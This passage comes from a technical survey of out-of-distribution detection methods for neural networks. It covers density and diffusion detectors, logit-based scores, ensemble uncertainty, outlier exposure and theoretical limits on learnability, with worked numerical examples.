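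The method assumes that the background and the meaningful content are independent and that both models capture the background equally well. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* counts the second assumption as a disadvantage, and Valdenegro-Toro adds that developers must first discover the background statistics of their data. Ren and colleagues chose the amount of corruption using other OOD data, but report that simulated OOD data can be used instead.

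Subtracting a background model does not always help either. *Resultant* (2024) shows that, on average, it widens the gap between familiar and OOD inputs only if the background model gives the OOD inputs a higher likelihood than the familiar ones. This is plausible for house numbers under a CIFAR-10 model, because they are simpler images. If the OOD inputs are more complex than the familiar ones, the subtraction could make detection worse. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, found that methods that train a network on altered inputs as stand-ins for outliers also fail on some OOD datasets. Their alternative computes a likelihood-ratio statistic from a single generative model and needs no stand-ins.

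### Diffusion models and several measurements

Recent detectors often use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images step by step. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) use one in their method, DISC, which compares images at many stages of denoising and by several measures, including structural similarity and similarity as people perceive it. DISC produces a list of measurements instead of a single score. It matched or outperformed leading detectors on image and tabular data, and it could also identify the type of shift, which matters because a system might discard a corrupted image but learn from a new class. In the paper's tests of existing detectors, including Mahalanobis distance, the scores separated OOD from familiar images well but overlapped heavily between different types of OOD image.

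Jaziri and colleagues extend an earlier theorem to show why a single score must miss some new distributions. If many different inputs share the same score, a new distribution can change how often each of them occurs without changing the distribution of scores. A detector using only that score will flag inputs from the new distribution no more often than inputs from the familiar one. In the 100-dimensional Gaussian, for example, keeping only the samples whose first coordinate is positive leaves the distribution of distances from the center unchanged, so a typicality test cannot detect the difference.

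DISC relies on at least one of its measurements responding to whatever shift occurs. Adding measurements makes this more likely, but the same construction still works when different inputs can have identical values on all of them. Li and colleagues go further and argue that generative models, including diffusion models, are in principle not well suited to OOD detection.

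## Model uncertainty as a sign of unfamiliarity

Distance and density scores compare an input with the training data. A simpler approach uses only the classifier's output and treats uncertainty in it as a sign of unfamiliarity. This requires no stored features or second model, but it fails when the classifier is confident about an input unlike any in its training data.

### Scores from the final layer

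The simplest uncertainty score is the maximum softmax probability, which flags an input if the classifier's largest class probability is low. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) found that these probabilities are misleading on their own. For example, a network trained on MNIST digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. Its confidence was usually even higher for real digits, so the score still separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 0.90. The score did worse on text that resembled the training data. For a network trained to label parts of speech in newspaper articles, the AUROC was 0.80 for words from tweets and 0.61 for words from blogs.

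The softmax score also has trouble when many classes look alike. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes gives a familiar photograph of a husky a logit of 12 for "husky", 12 for "malamute" and 0 for everything else. The largest probability is 0.50, because the two breeds split the total almost entirely between them. An OOD image with one logit of 9 and the rest at 0 gets 0.89, so the husky looks more novel. The largest logit ranks them correctly, because it is 12 for the husky and 9 for the OOD image.

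*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed using this maximum logit for that reason. The method raised the average AUROC from 0.760 to 0.858 when the familiar classes were 365 kinds of scene. The gain was smaller on ImageNet (0.852 to 0.872) and almost zero on CIFAR-10, which has only ten fairly distinct classes.

The energy score uses all the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as

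$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$ and a higher energy indicates novelty. The table compares the three scores on two sets of logits.

| Logits | Largest softmax probability | Largest logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0, 0) | 0.9999 | 10 | −10.0 |
| (5, −5, −5) | 0.9999 | 5 | −5.0 |

The second row is the first with 5 subtracted from every logit. This raises the energy by 5 but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Energy and maximum logit usually give similar rankings, because the negative energy exceeds the largest logit by at most the logarithm of the number of classes, or 2.3 for ten classes.

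On CIFAR-10, replacing the softmax score with energy reduced the average FPR@95 over six OOD datasets from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on two of the six datasets. In experiments, familiar images tend to have lower energy, but the usual training loss does not guarantee this. The loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so it is identical for the two rows of the table. Liu and colleagues nevertheless argue that energy is aligned with the density of the inputs because training lowers the energy of familiar images.

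The softmax score remains useful for catching errors on familiar classes. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that simple probability-based scores caught these errors best, while other scores were best at OOD detection. In *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) report that the softmax score caught errors better than both energy and maximum logit on three of four video datasets. This makes sense because many such errors come from uncertainty between known classes.

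### Confidence far from the data

All three scores depend on the logits, which can become extreme far from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large class of networks becomes almost certain of its answer if an input moves far enough in almost any direction. These networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero and leave positive values unchanged. The proof works as follows:

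1. For any input, some of the units output zero and the others pass their values on. As long as this pattern stays the same, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
2. The patterns divide the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. The outermost regions extend to infinity.
3. Multiplying an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$ moves it outward along a straight line. The line cannot re-enter a region it has left, so it eventually stays in one region.
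4. In that region, the logit for class $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. The class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ pulls ahead of the others in proportion to $\alpha$, so its softmax probability approaches 1.

For example, if the "cat" logit exceeds the "dog" logit by $0.2\alpha$, the probability of "cat" is 0.55 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.88 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha = 50$. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides the logits by a constant, only delays this rise in confidence. With a constant of 10, the input must go ten times as far to reach the same confidence. Energy isn't a reliable safeguard either, because if the winning logit keeps rising, the energy keeps falling, and the input eventually looks more familiar than any training image.

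The theorem requires that no two classes have the same $v_k$ in any region, a condition that Hein and colleagues consider almost certain to hold for a normally trained network. It also covers "leaky" ReLUs, which shrink negative values instead of setting them to zero, but not every kind of network. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns that people often overstate the theorem's scope.

The theorem's most important condition is that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. To test whether the problem still arises, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. After they brought the pixels back into the valid range, networks trained on four datasets were still more than 95% confident about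 at least 98.7% of the noise images.

A different architecture can avoid the problem. Hein and colleagues prove that a radial basis function network, whose logits are sums of bumps centered on the training examples, gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data. They had no comparable guarantee for ordinary deep networks, so they changed the training instead. Their first method adds noise images to the training data and penalizes confidence on them. The second also searches around each noise image for the variation that produces the highest confidence, and penalizes the confidence on that variation.

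For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the second method lowered average confidence on house numbers from 0.80 to 0.26 and raised the AUROC from 0.850 to 0.981, without increasing the error rate on familiar images. It made no real difference on CIFAR-100, whose images are more similar to the training data, and average confidence there stayed at 0.76. The underlying problem also remained, because a large enough factor still produced 99.9% confidence, although the median factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

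### Training on chosen outliers

Outlier exposure applies the same idea to real data. The developer collects examples that do not belong to any known class and trains the classifier to be unsure about them. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) reports that what a model learns from one set of outliers also helps it detect others. For a classifier with $K$ classes, the training loss is

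$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \log p_k(x')\right]$$

The first term is the usual loss, which rewards a high probability for the correct class $y$. The second is lowest when all classes have equal probability, and $\beta$ sets its weight. If a cat-dog classifier gives an airplane probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the second term is 1.20 before weighting. At 0.5 and 0.5, it falls to its minimum of 0.69, and the airplane gets the highest softmax novelty score possible with two classes.

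Liu and colleagues developed a version of outlier exposure that trains on energy. It penalizes familiar images with energy above one limit and outliers with energy below a second, higher limit, which opens a gap between the two groups. They took their outliers from a huge collection of small photographs, after removing everything that appeared in the CIFAR datasets. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the average FPR@95 was 33% for energy without outlier training, 8.5% for ordinary outlier exposure, and 3.3% for the energy version.

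These are large improvements, but they depend on outliers chosen in advance, and Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure can also reduce accuracy.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A classifier can be unsure because the input is ambiguous or because it has learned too little about that kind of input. The first kind of uncertainty, called aleatoric, comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data. *JUCAL* (2026) describes it as the uncertainty that would remain even for someone who knew the true probability of every label. For example, a photograph may be too blurred for anyone to tell whether it shows a cat or a dog. More training photographs would not help, although a second photograph of the same animal might. The second kind, called epistemic, comes from a lack of knowledge and should shrink with more training data, so it seems the better sign of novelty.

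One probability distribution over the classes cannot separate the two kinds, since 0.5 for "cat" and 0.5 for "dog" could reflect either. The usual solution is to compare the answers of several models. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which for probabilities $p_k$ is

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Entropy is zero bits when one class has a probability of 1, and one bit when two classes each have a probability of 0.5. For $M$ models with predictions $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(M)}$ and average prediction $\bar{p}$, the total uncertainty splits into two parts:

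$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p^{(m)}) + I$$

The first part is the expected entropy, which is the average uncertainty of the individual models. It serves as the measure of aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder, $I$, is the mutual information between the label and the choice of model. It measures how much the models disagree and serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. The table shows the calculation for two cat-dog classifiers.

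| Input | First model (cat, dog) | Second model (cat, dog) | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual breed | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Blurred photograph | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Airplane | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.001 |

Total entropy is the same for the unusual breed and the blurred photograph, but only the unusual breed produces disagreement. A detector based on disagreement would therefore correctly flag the unusual breed and accept the blurred photograph. It would also accept the airplane, because both models make the same mistake.

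Mutual information is also an imperfect measure of ignorance. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) reports the criticism that it is not highest under complete ignorance. Suppose a large set of models must choose between "cat" and "dog", and their probabilities for "cat" are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a common way of representing no knowledge. The mutual information is then about 0.28 bits, but it would be 1 bit if half the models were certain of "cat" and the other half were certain of "dog".

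In practice, the two parts are hard to separate. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested a wide range of methods on ImageNet and found none that estimated each kind of uncertainty without mixing in the other.

### Ensembles and Bayesian approximations

The decomposition needs several models that all fit the training data. The deep ensemble method of *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) obtains them by training the same kind of network several times from different random weights. Each run can end in a different solution. The ensemble predicts by averaging its members' probabilities. Ideally, the members agree where the data determine the answer and differ elsewhere.

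A Bayesian neural network starts from a probability distribution over all possible weights. Training data make some weights more plausible than others, and the network's prediction averages over the weights according to their plausibility. An exact average would take too much computation for a large network, so researchers approximate it. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, do this with dropout, a training technique that switches off random units. Their method, Monte Carlo dropout, keeps switching off random units after training, so running the same input through the network several times gives a set of different predictions.

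The Laplace approximation instead turns one trained network into a distribution. It centers a Gaussian on the trained weights and gives a weight a small variance if changing it would quickly worsen the fit to the training data. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved that a Gaussian over the weights, even those of the final layer alone, limits a two-class network's confidence far from the data. With a single feature $\phi$ whose weight has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the logit $\mu\phi$ becomes approximately

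$$z = \frac{\mu\phi}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\sigma^2\phi^2}}$$

For large $\phi$, the numerator and denominator grow at the same rate, so $z$ levels off. If the mean and variance are both 1, a feature value of 10 gives a confidence of 0.83, compared with 0.99995 for the ordinary network, and the confidence never exceeds 0.84 at any feature value. The method does not change which class the network chooses. For more than two classes, Kristiadi and colleagues have experimental support but no proof.

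A limit below 1 may still be too high to be useful. If the variance in the example is 0.01 instead of 1, confidence can exceed 0.999999. A developer can widen the Gaussian, but this also reduces confidence on familiar inputs. More training data tends to narrow the Gaussian. Li and colleagues applied a final-layer Laplace approximation to a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, OOD detection worsened and approached the performance of an ordinary network. They argue that with unlimited familiar data, epistemic uncertainty would vanish even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist.

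### Recent evidence on ensembles

Deep ensembles usually do better than substitutes that use fewer resources. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on images of house numbers. Their comparison included BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights to save memory. The table's last two columns give a measure of disagreement closely related to mutual information.

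| Method | AUROC | Disagreement on CIFAR-10 | Disagreement on house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.893 | None | None |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.884 | 0.022 | 0.122 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.888 | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.924 | 0.037 | 0.277 |

The deep ensemble's members disagreed more than seven times as much on house numbers as on familiar images. BatchEnsemble's members were nearly identical, so it performed like a single network. Monte Carlo dropout produced disagreement on the house numbers, but its AUROC was no better than the single network's.

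Zamyatin and colleagues also measured calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. They followed a test procedure from *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, an earlier large comparison by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019). On familiar images, the deep ensemble's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points. On heavily corrupted versions of those images, the ensemble's accuracy fell from 95% to 58% and the gap grew to 21 points. The single network's gap was 32 points, so the ensemble was better but still poorly calibrated.

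The networks in an ensemble tend to disagree less as they get larger. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse and suggests that a large network already averages over many smaller ones within it. Kirsch divided 24 networks into groups, averaged the predictions within each group and measured disagreement between the groups. With larger groups, disagreement on house numbers shrank and the AUROC slowly fell. When Kirsch instead made individual networks wider, disagreement also shrank, but the AUROC for telling digits from clothing rose slightly. Disagreement can therefore still rank inputs correctly even when there is less of it, but a threshold chosen for a small network may flag almost nothing in a large one.

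Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, found that part of the collapse follows from the arithmetic. They prove that, with two classes and low total entropy, the share due to disagreement (the epistemic share) is largest when all members but one are completely certain of the same class. If four of five members are certain of "cat" and the fifth gives "dog" a probability of 1%, the total entropy is 0.021 bits, and disagreement accounts for only 22% of it. With ten members, nine of them certain, the share is 29%. Very confident members therefore keep the epistemic share low whether or not the input is familiar, although a larger ensemble raises the limit.

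In experiments that held out three classes of CIFAR-10 or MNIST as OOD, the epistemic share of uncertainty fell to about 20% for the largest networks, but OOD detection improved with network size. Expected entropy, which is supposed to measure aleatoric uncertainty, often detected the held-out classes better than disagreement between ensemble members did. This undermines the main reason for using disagreement as the novelty score, though the ensemble may still be useful because its average prediction is better.

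Ensemble members can also agree too much in small networks. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), which examined networks that process data about connected objects, the members learned very similar functions and kept agreeing under covariate shift, even as their errors grew. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, attributes this kind of failure to the use of disagreement itself, which involves no explicit comparison with the training inputs and so reveals unfamiliarity only if the members happen to respond differently.

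*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines models for satellite images. When clouds covered much of the image, temperature scaling left calibration essentially unchanged and ensembles helped only partly. Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty depends on how similar an input's features are to those of known examples, roughly halved the overconfidence at comparable accuracy.

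## What detectors trained only on familiar data cannot know

Better scores, normalized features and ensembles can improve detection, but they still depend on what a network learned from familiar data. Li and colleagues argue that this dependence is the basic problem and that no new score computed from the same network can solve it.

### Features the classifier never learned

Their argument runs as follows:

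1. Training rewards a classifier only for telling its known classes apart, so it has no reason to learn features that don't help with that.
2. A new class may differ from the known ones only in features that the classifier did not learn.
3. Inputs from that class then have much the same features as familiar inputs. They also have much the same logits, because the network computes logits from features.
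4. No detector that uses only those features or logits can tell the two apart.

This is how a cat-dog classifier can confidently mislabel an airplane. Airplanes are easy to tell from animals, but training on only cats and dogs never required the classifier to learn the difference.

On this view, existing scores measure the wrong thing. A distance score measures whether an input's features are unusual, and a logit score measures whether the classifier fails to clearly favor one known label. Either can occur when an input comes from a different source, but neither is the same as coming from a different source. The second premise needs evidence, because a network may learn more than its task requires. Only experiments can show how often real networks map new classes to familiar features.

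In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained a small network on the airplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10, and it reached 95% accuracy. They then tested it on dogs, whose features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

For networks trained on ImageNet, they measured how much of the error comes from the features. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and OOD images, then tested it on held-out images of both kinds. They call this classifier an oracle, because an ordinary detector has no OOD examples to learn from. They use 1 minus the oracle's AUROC to estimate the error that no detector using those features can remove.

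The hardest test used ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of things outside the thousand ImageNet classes. Even with features from the largest model, a version of DINOv2 trained without labels on internet-scale image data, the oracle ranked over 5% of pairs of OOD and familiar images the wrong way round. The oracle draws only flat boundaries, and a curved one might separate more of the images, so Li and colleagues go slightly too far in calling this error irreducible. Still, all six ordinary detectors they tried did worse than the oracle.

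Part of that gap arises because familiar data alone does not reveal which features will distinguish OOD inputs. When Li and colleagues restricted Mahalanobis distance to the directions in feature space that worked best for a given OOD dataset, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. Choosing those directions required OOD images, and directions chosen for one dataset did not generalize to others. In one network, the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made it harder to detect pictures of textures and wildlife.

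### Unsure about the label, or about the source

Li and colleagues tested logit scores on 14 networks, with ImageNet as the familiar data and three OOD datasets. The average FPR@95 was 66.5% for the softmax score and over 60% for the alternatives, including maximum logit and energy. Larger models did better but still accepted many OOD images. On ImageNet-OOD, the maximum logit accepted 80% of them with ResNet-50, an older standard network, and 45% with the largest DINOv2 model.

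Logit scores misjudged both familiar and unfamiliar images. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from more than one class, so a good classifier should be unsure how to label them even though they are familiar. Logit scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The networks were also as confident about pictures of striped textures as about familiar images, and every logit score performed close to chance on them.

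A test on text gave even higher miss rates, but it is weaker evidence. BART, a language model trained here to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accepted as familiar at least 95% of sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions. SNLI uses the same three labels as BART's training data: the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The shift is therefore in the kind of text, and the model's high confidence may be justified for many of the pairs.

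### The usual remedies

Combining distances with logits did not consistently beat using either alone, because both fail when the features overlap. Ensembles and Bayesian methods have a further problem, because their epistemic uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate.

Outlier exposure trains a classifier to be unsure about chosen outliers. When Li and colleagues applied it to a CIFAR-10 classifier, it improved the detection of most new-class datasets, though not of handwritten digits. But under covariate shift, when the classifier was tested on corrupted photographs and on pictures of the same classes from other collections, its accuracy was over 10% lower than with ordinary training. A classifier that has learned to be unsure about a wide range of images is evidently less able to label unusual pictures of familiar things.

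Another remedy is to add an "unknown" class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of unknown objects. The network learned to reject bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did not reliably reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

### Low density and the probability of being OOD

A generative model has to account for the whole input, so it should not ignore whatever fails to separate the known classes. Li and colleagues object that the density of familiar data still isn't the quantity a detector needs. Let $p(x)$ be the density of familiar inputs, $q(x)$ the density of OOD inputs, and $\pi$ the share of inputs that are OOD. By Bayes' rule,

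$$p(\text{OOD} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\, q(x)}{\pi\, q(x) + (1 - \pi)\, p(x)}$$

Familiar data provide information about $p$, but not about $q$ or $\pi$.

Their example has a single feature. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD inputs follow one with mean 2 and variance 1. The ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ is then $e^{2x-2}$. The table is for the case where half of all inputs are OOD.

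| $x$ | Familiar density $p(x)$ | OOD density $q(x)$ | Probability that the input is OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.0044 | 0.0000015 | 0.0003 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.054 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.0044 | 0.24 | 0.98 |

A density score is the same for the inputs −3 and 3, although the first is almost certainly familiar and the second almost certainly OOD. A detector that uses the exact $p(x)$ and flags low densities has an AUROC of 0.855. If the detector instead uses a normal distribution with its mean far below zero, it models the familiar data very badly. But this density falls steadily as $x$ rises, so the detector ranks the inputs almost exactly by $x$, and its AUROC approaches 0.921, the highest possible for these two distributions. Li and colleagues therefore describe the optimal mean for detection as minus infinity.

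An image model can also fit the familiar data less well yet detect unfamiliar data better. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, took a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 and treated the images it generates as the familiar data, so that they knew the true density. They then trained a second Glow model on 40,000 of those images. The second model fitted the familiar data less well than the true density did, but it detected photographs of celebrities' faces better, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96.

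These examples depend on overlap between the two distributions. If OOD inputs never fall where familiar ones can, the true familiar density is zero for every OOD input, and an exact density model separates OOD inputs from familiar ones perfectly. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath think this is probably the case for CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers, since nobody would expect the CIFAR-10 source ever to produce a house number. They therefore attribute the well-known house-number failure to errors in the models, and reject the explanation that house numbers have high density under the true distribution but are not typical of it.

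A small error in a model's probabilities can make it rank unfamiliar images above familiar ones. Suppose there are a million familiar images, all equally likely, and a model wrongly assigns 1% of the probability to 10,000 unfamiliar ones, spread evenly. Each unfamiliar image then has a probability of 1 in a million, compared with 0.99 in a million for each familiar image. The model still generates familiar images 99% of the time, and its average negative log-likelihood on them rises by only 0.01, from about 13.82 to 13.83, so it can still score very well on the usual measures.

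Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath admit that nobody can test the assumption of no overlap. If the assumption holds, better density models could in principle solve the house-number problem, but they would have to be accurate in regions that contain no training data and have little effect on the images the models generate.

Even a perfect estimate of the training data's density would not determine what should count as unfamiliar. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If the two species are equally common, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model of breed frequencies would rate every dog as more novel than any cat, which is useless for detecting other animals.

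### What the theorems assume

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also proved that any score computed from a single input must miss some new distributions, even if the detector knows the familiar distribution exactly. The theorem's main condition is that inputs with the same score still vary, at least over some range of scores into which familiar inputs fall with positive probability. Jaziri and colleagues later extended the theorem.

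A different score may detect a distribution that the first one misses, but it will miss others. The theorem does not provide a single distribution that every score misses, and it does not show that these misses matter in practice.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when an algorithm can learn a detector from familiar examples alone. They call the task learnable if the algorithm's expected loss approaches the lowest loss its class of models can achieve as the number of examples grows. The same rate of improvement must hold for every permitted pair of familiar and OOD distributions, and their results depend on which pairs are permitted.

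If all pairs are permitted, overlap again makes the task unlearnable for any class of models that offers a real choice about what to reject. In the example with two normal distributions, the cutoff on $x$ that minimizes errors is 1 if half of all inputs are OOD, 2.1 if a tenth are, and 3.3 if a hundredth are. Familiar training data contain no information about this share, so no algorithm can find the right cutoff from them. The formal result for overlapping distributions assumes that the OOD share is unknown and that the class of models can bring the error down to zero on familiar inputs alone and on OOD inputs alone. With one known class, a model that accepts everything makes no errors on familiar inputs, and a model that rejects everything makes none on OOD inputs.

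Ruling out overlap is not enough. Fang and colleagues prove that the task remains unlearnable under three further conditions:

- For every input, the class contains some model that rejects it.
- There is no limit on how many inputs a model can accept.
- The class has a finite VC dimension, which means there is a largest number of inputs that its models can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way.

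Neural networks of a fixed size generally meet these conditions when inputs can vary continuously. If the number of possible inputs is finite, a large enough network can make the task learnable, given a mild condition on the loss. The number of possible digital images is finite, but at the size used in CIFAR-10 it is about $10^{7398}$. An algorithm could satisfy the definition by storing nearly every image the source can produce and accepting only those. The guarantee is therefore of little use for judging what can be learned from a realistic number of images.

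Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the negative result. Without overlap, the task can still be unlearnable even if the models are unrestricted and the number of examples needed may vary between distributions. They also found conditions that make it learnable. The table combines both papers' results for continuous inputs.

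| What the detector may assume | Learnable from familiar data? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| Familiar and OOD inputs never overlap | No |
| A gap of at least a known size separates them | Yes |
| They never overlap, and the density of one of them is smooth to a known degree | Yes |
| They never overlap, and familiar inputs have a density and fill a convex region (one without dents or holes) | Yes, but nobody can fix the number of examples in advance |

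For the third and fourth rows, one can fix the number of examples in advance if the familiar region has a known maximum size. Where a gap separates familiar from OOD inputs, the detector accepts any input whose distance to a training example is less than the width of the gap. It never accepts an OOD input, and false alarms become rarer as training examples fill the familiar region. Fang and colleagues similarly conclude that far-OOD detection is learnable with suitable models, while near-OOD detection may involve overlap and remains an open question.

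The gap has to exist in the space where the detector measures distance. Photographs of cats and dogs may be well separated as images, but the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gave them overlapping features. A guarantee that assumes a gap does not apply to a detector that uses those features.

### Pretraining on much more data

The most successful reply to Li and colleagues has been to use a network trained on far more than the familiar classes. This broader training encourages the network to learn many features that the final task doesn't require, so the first premise no longer fully applies. Li and colleagues accept that extensive pretraining generally helps but maintain that it doesn't remove the underlying mismatch.

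Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, tested this on 59 combinations of pretrained model and task. They left the models unchanged and fitted detectors to the features of familiar inputs, without class labels. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, features from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, gave an AUROC of 0.943. This nearly matched models that other researchers had trained on the familiar classes. As the pretrained models grew, a simple Mahalanobis distance caught up with a more elaborate score based on a diffusion model. The result supports Li and colleagues' diagnosis that features limit detection, but it also shows that developers can reduce this limitation considerably.

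Results on the usual ImageNet benchmarks are also much better than the averages for logit scores. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports an average FPR@95 of 20% over four OOD datasets for a CLIP-based method.

A model's pretraining data may already include the supposedly unfamiliar classes. Li and colleagues found that models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that ImageNet-OOD's images come from, had much higher AUROC on ImageNet-OOD but almost the same accuracy on the familiar classes. This helps if pretraining covers whatever turns up in use, but the test no longer measures how well the detector handles things absent from all its training data.

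In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, a new benchmark, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) looked for OOD images among the 50,000 in ImageNet's own validation set. An earlier project that re-examined the labels had assigned none of the thousand classes to 2,597 images. Annotators checked these using image searches and AI-generated descriptions. They found that 962 did show an object from one of the classes and 980 were too ambiguous to decide. The other 655 clearly showed something else, such as a Denison barb, a freshwater fish originally labelled an electric ray.

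Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight classifiers with 21 detectors each. With its best detector, ResNet-50 had an FPR@95 of 80.2%. The lowest FPR@95 in this group was 64.4%, from a DINOv3 model with seven billion parameters. They also tested models trained on images paired with text, some with methods that compare an image with a list of words for things outside the thousand classes. No combination of model and detector had an FPR@95 below 51%.

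These images are an extreme case, since they had already misled the people who labeled ImageNet. They also reveal a difficulty in Li and colleagues' question. The images came from the same source as the familiar data and were collected the same way, so they are OOD only in that their classes are new. ImageNet's training images went through a similar process and presumably include similar labeling mistakes, which would teach a classifier to accept such objects. Rozumnyi and colleagues suggest that earlier benchmarks may be easier partly because their OOD images come from elsewhere and differ in appearance as well as class.

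Faulty benchmarks can also make detectors look worse than they are. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports a near-OOD benchmark whose OOD set included one of the training classes. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper still found the same kind of gap between ordinary detectors and an oracle on a different set of benchmarks, so bad data cannot explain the whole problem.

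### Regularities in real shifts

The impossibility theorems cover all distributions, including ones that no camera would produce. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties, such as a gap between familiar and OOD inputs. If so, a developer might be able to choose a detector suited to the shifts that actually occur.

The comparison by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier partly supports this idea. They tested 22 scores on networks trained on four small-image datasets and sorted the OOD data into near, middle and far groups. In convolutional networks, energy and maximum logit did best on near OOD data, while scores based on class averages or decision boundaries did best as the OOD images became less similar to the training images. In vision transformers, a newer type of network, different scores did best in each group,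 often ones that measure how badly a simplified reconstruction fits the features. The patterns are regular, but they differ between types of network, and a developer rarely knows in advance how severe a shift will be.

Their method chooses detectors from the geometry of a network's features, so it doesn't require knowing the shift. After learning from one convolutional network, it shortlisted about eight of the 22 scores for versions of another. On average, the gap between the best shortlisted score and the best score overall was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single score used everywhere. But this measure assumes that someone can pick the best of the eight, which again requires knowledge of the OOD data. For 47 ImageNet models and for fine-tuned vision transformers, a random shortlist of the same size did about equally well.

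### Outliers that developers can anticipate

Developers can predict some unfamiliar inputs, and examples of them supply the information about $q(x)$ that familiar data lack. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath note that if a developer specifies the OOD distribution correctly, the best possible score is the ratio of an input's likelihoods under the familiar and OOD distributions. The large gains from outlier training on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this.

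The gains depend on how well the examples represent what comes later, as the cups and porcupines show. Li and colleagues think the most natural way to fix a classifier is to add an explicit "anything else" class, but only when the unfamiliar inputs are similar enough for a sample to represent them. They doubt this holds for self-driving cars, which will certainly meet unfamiliar things, but different ones each time.

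## Detecting a change while acting

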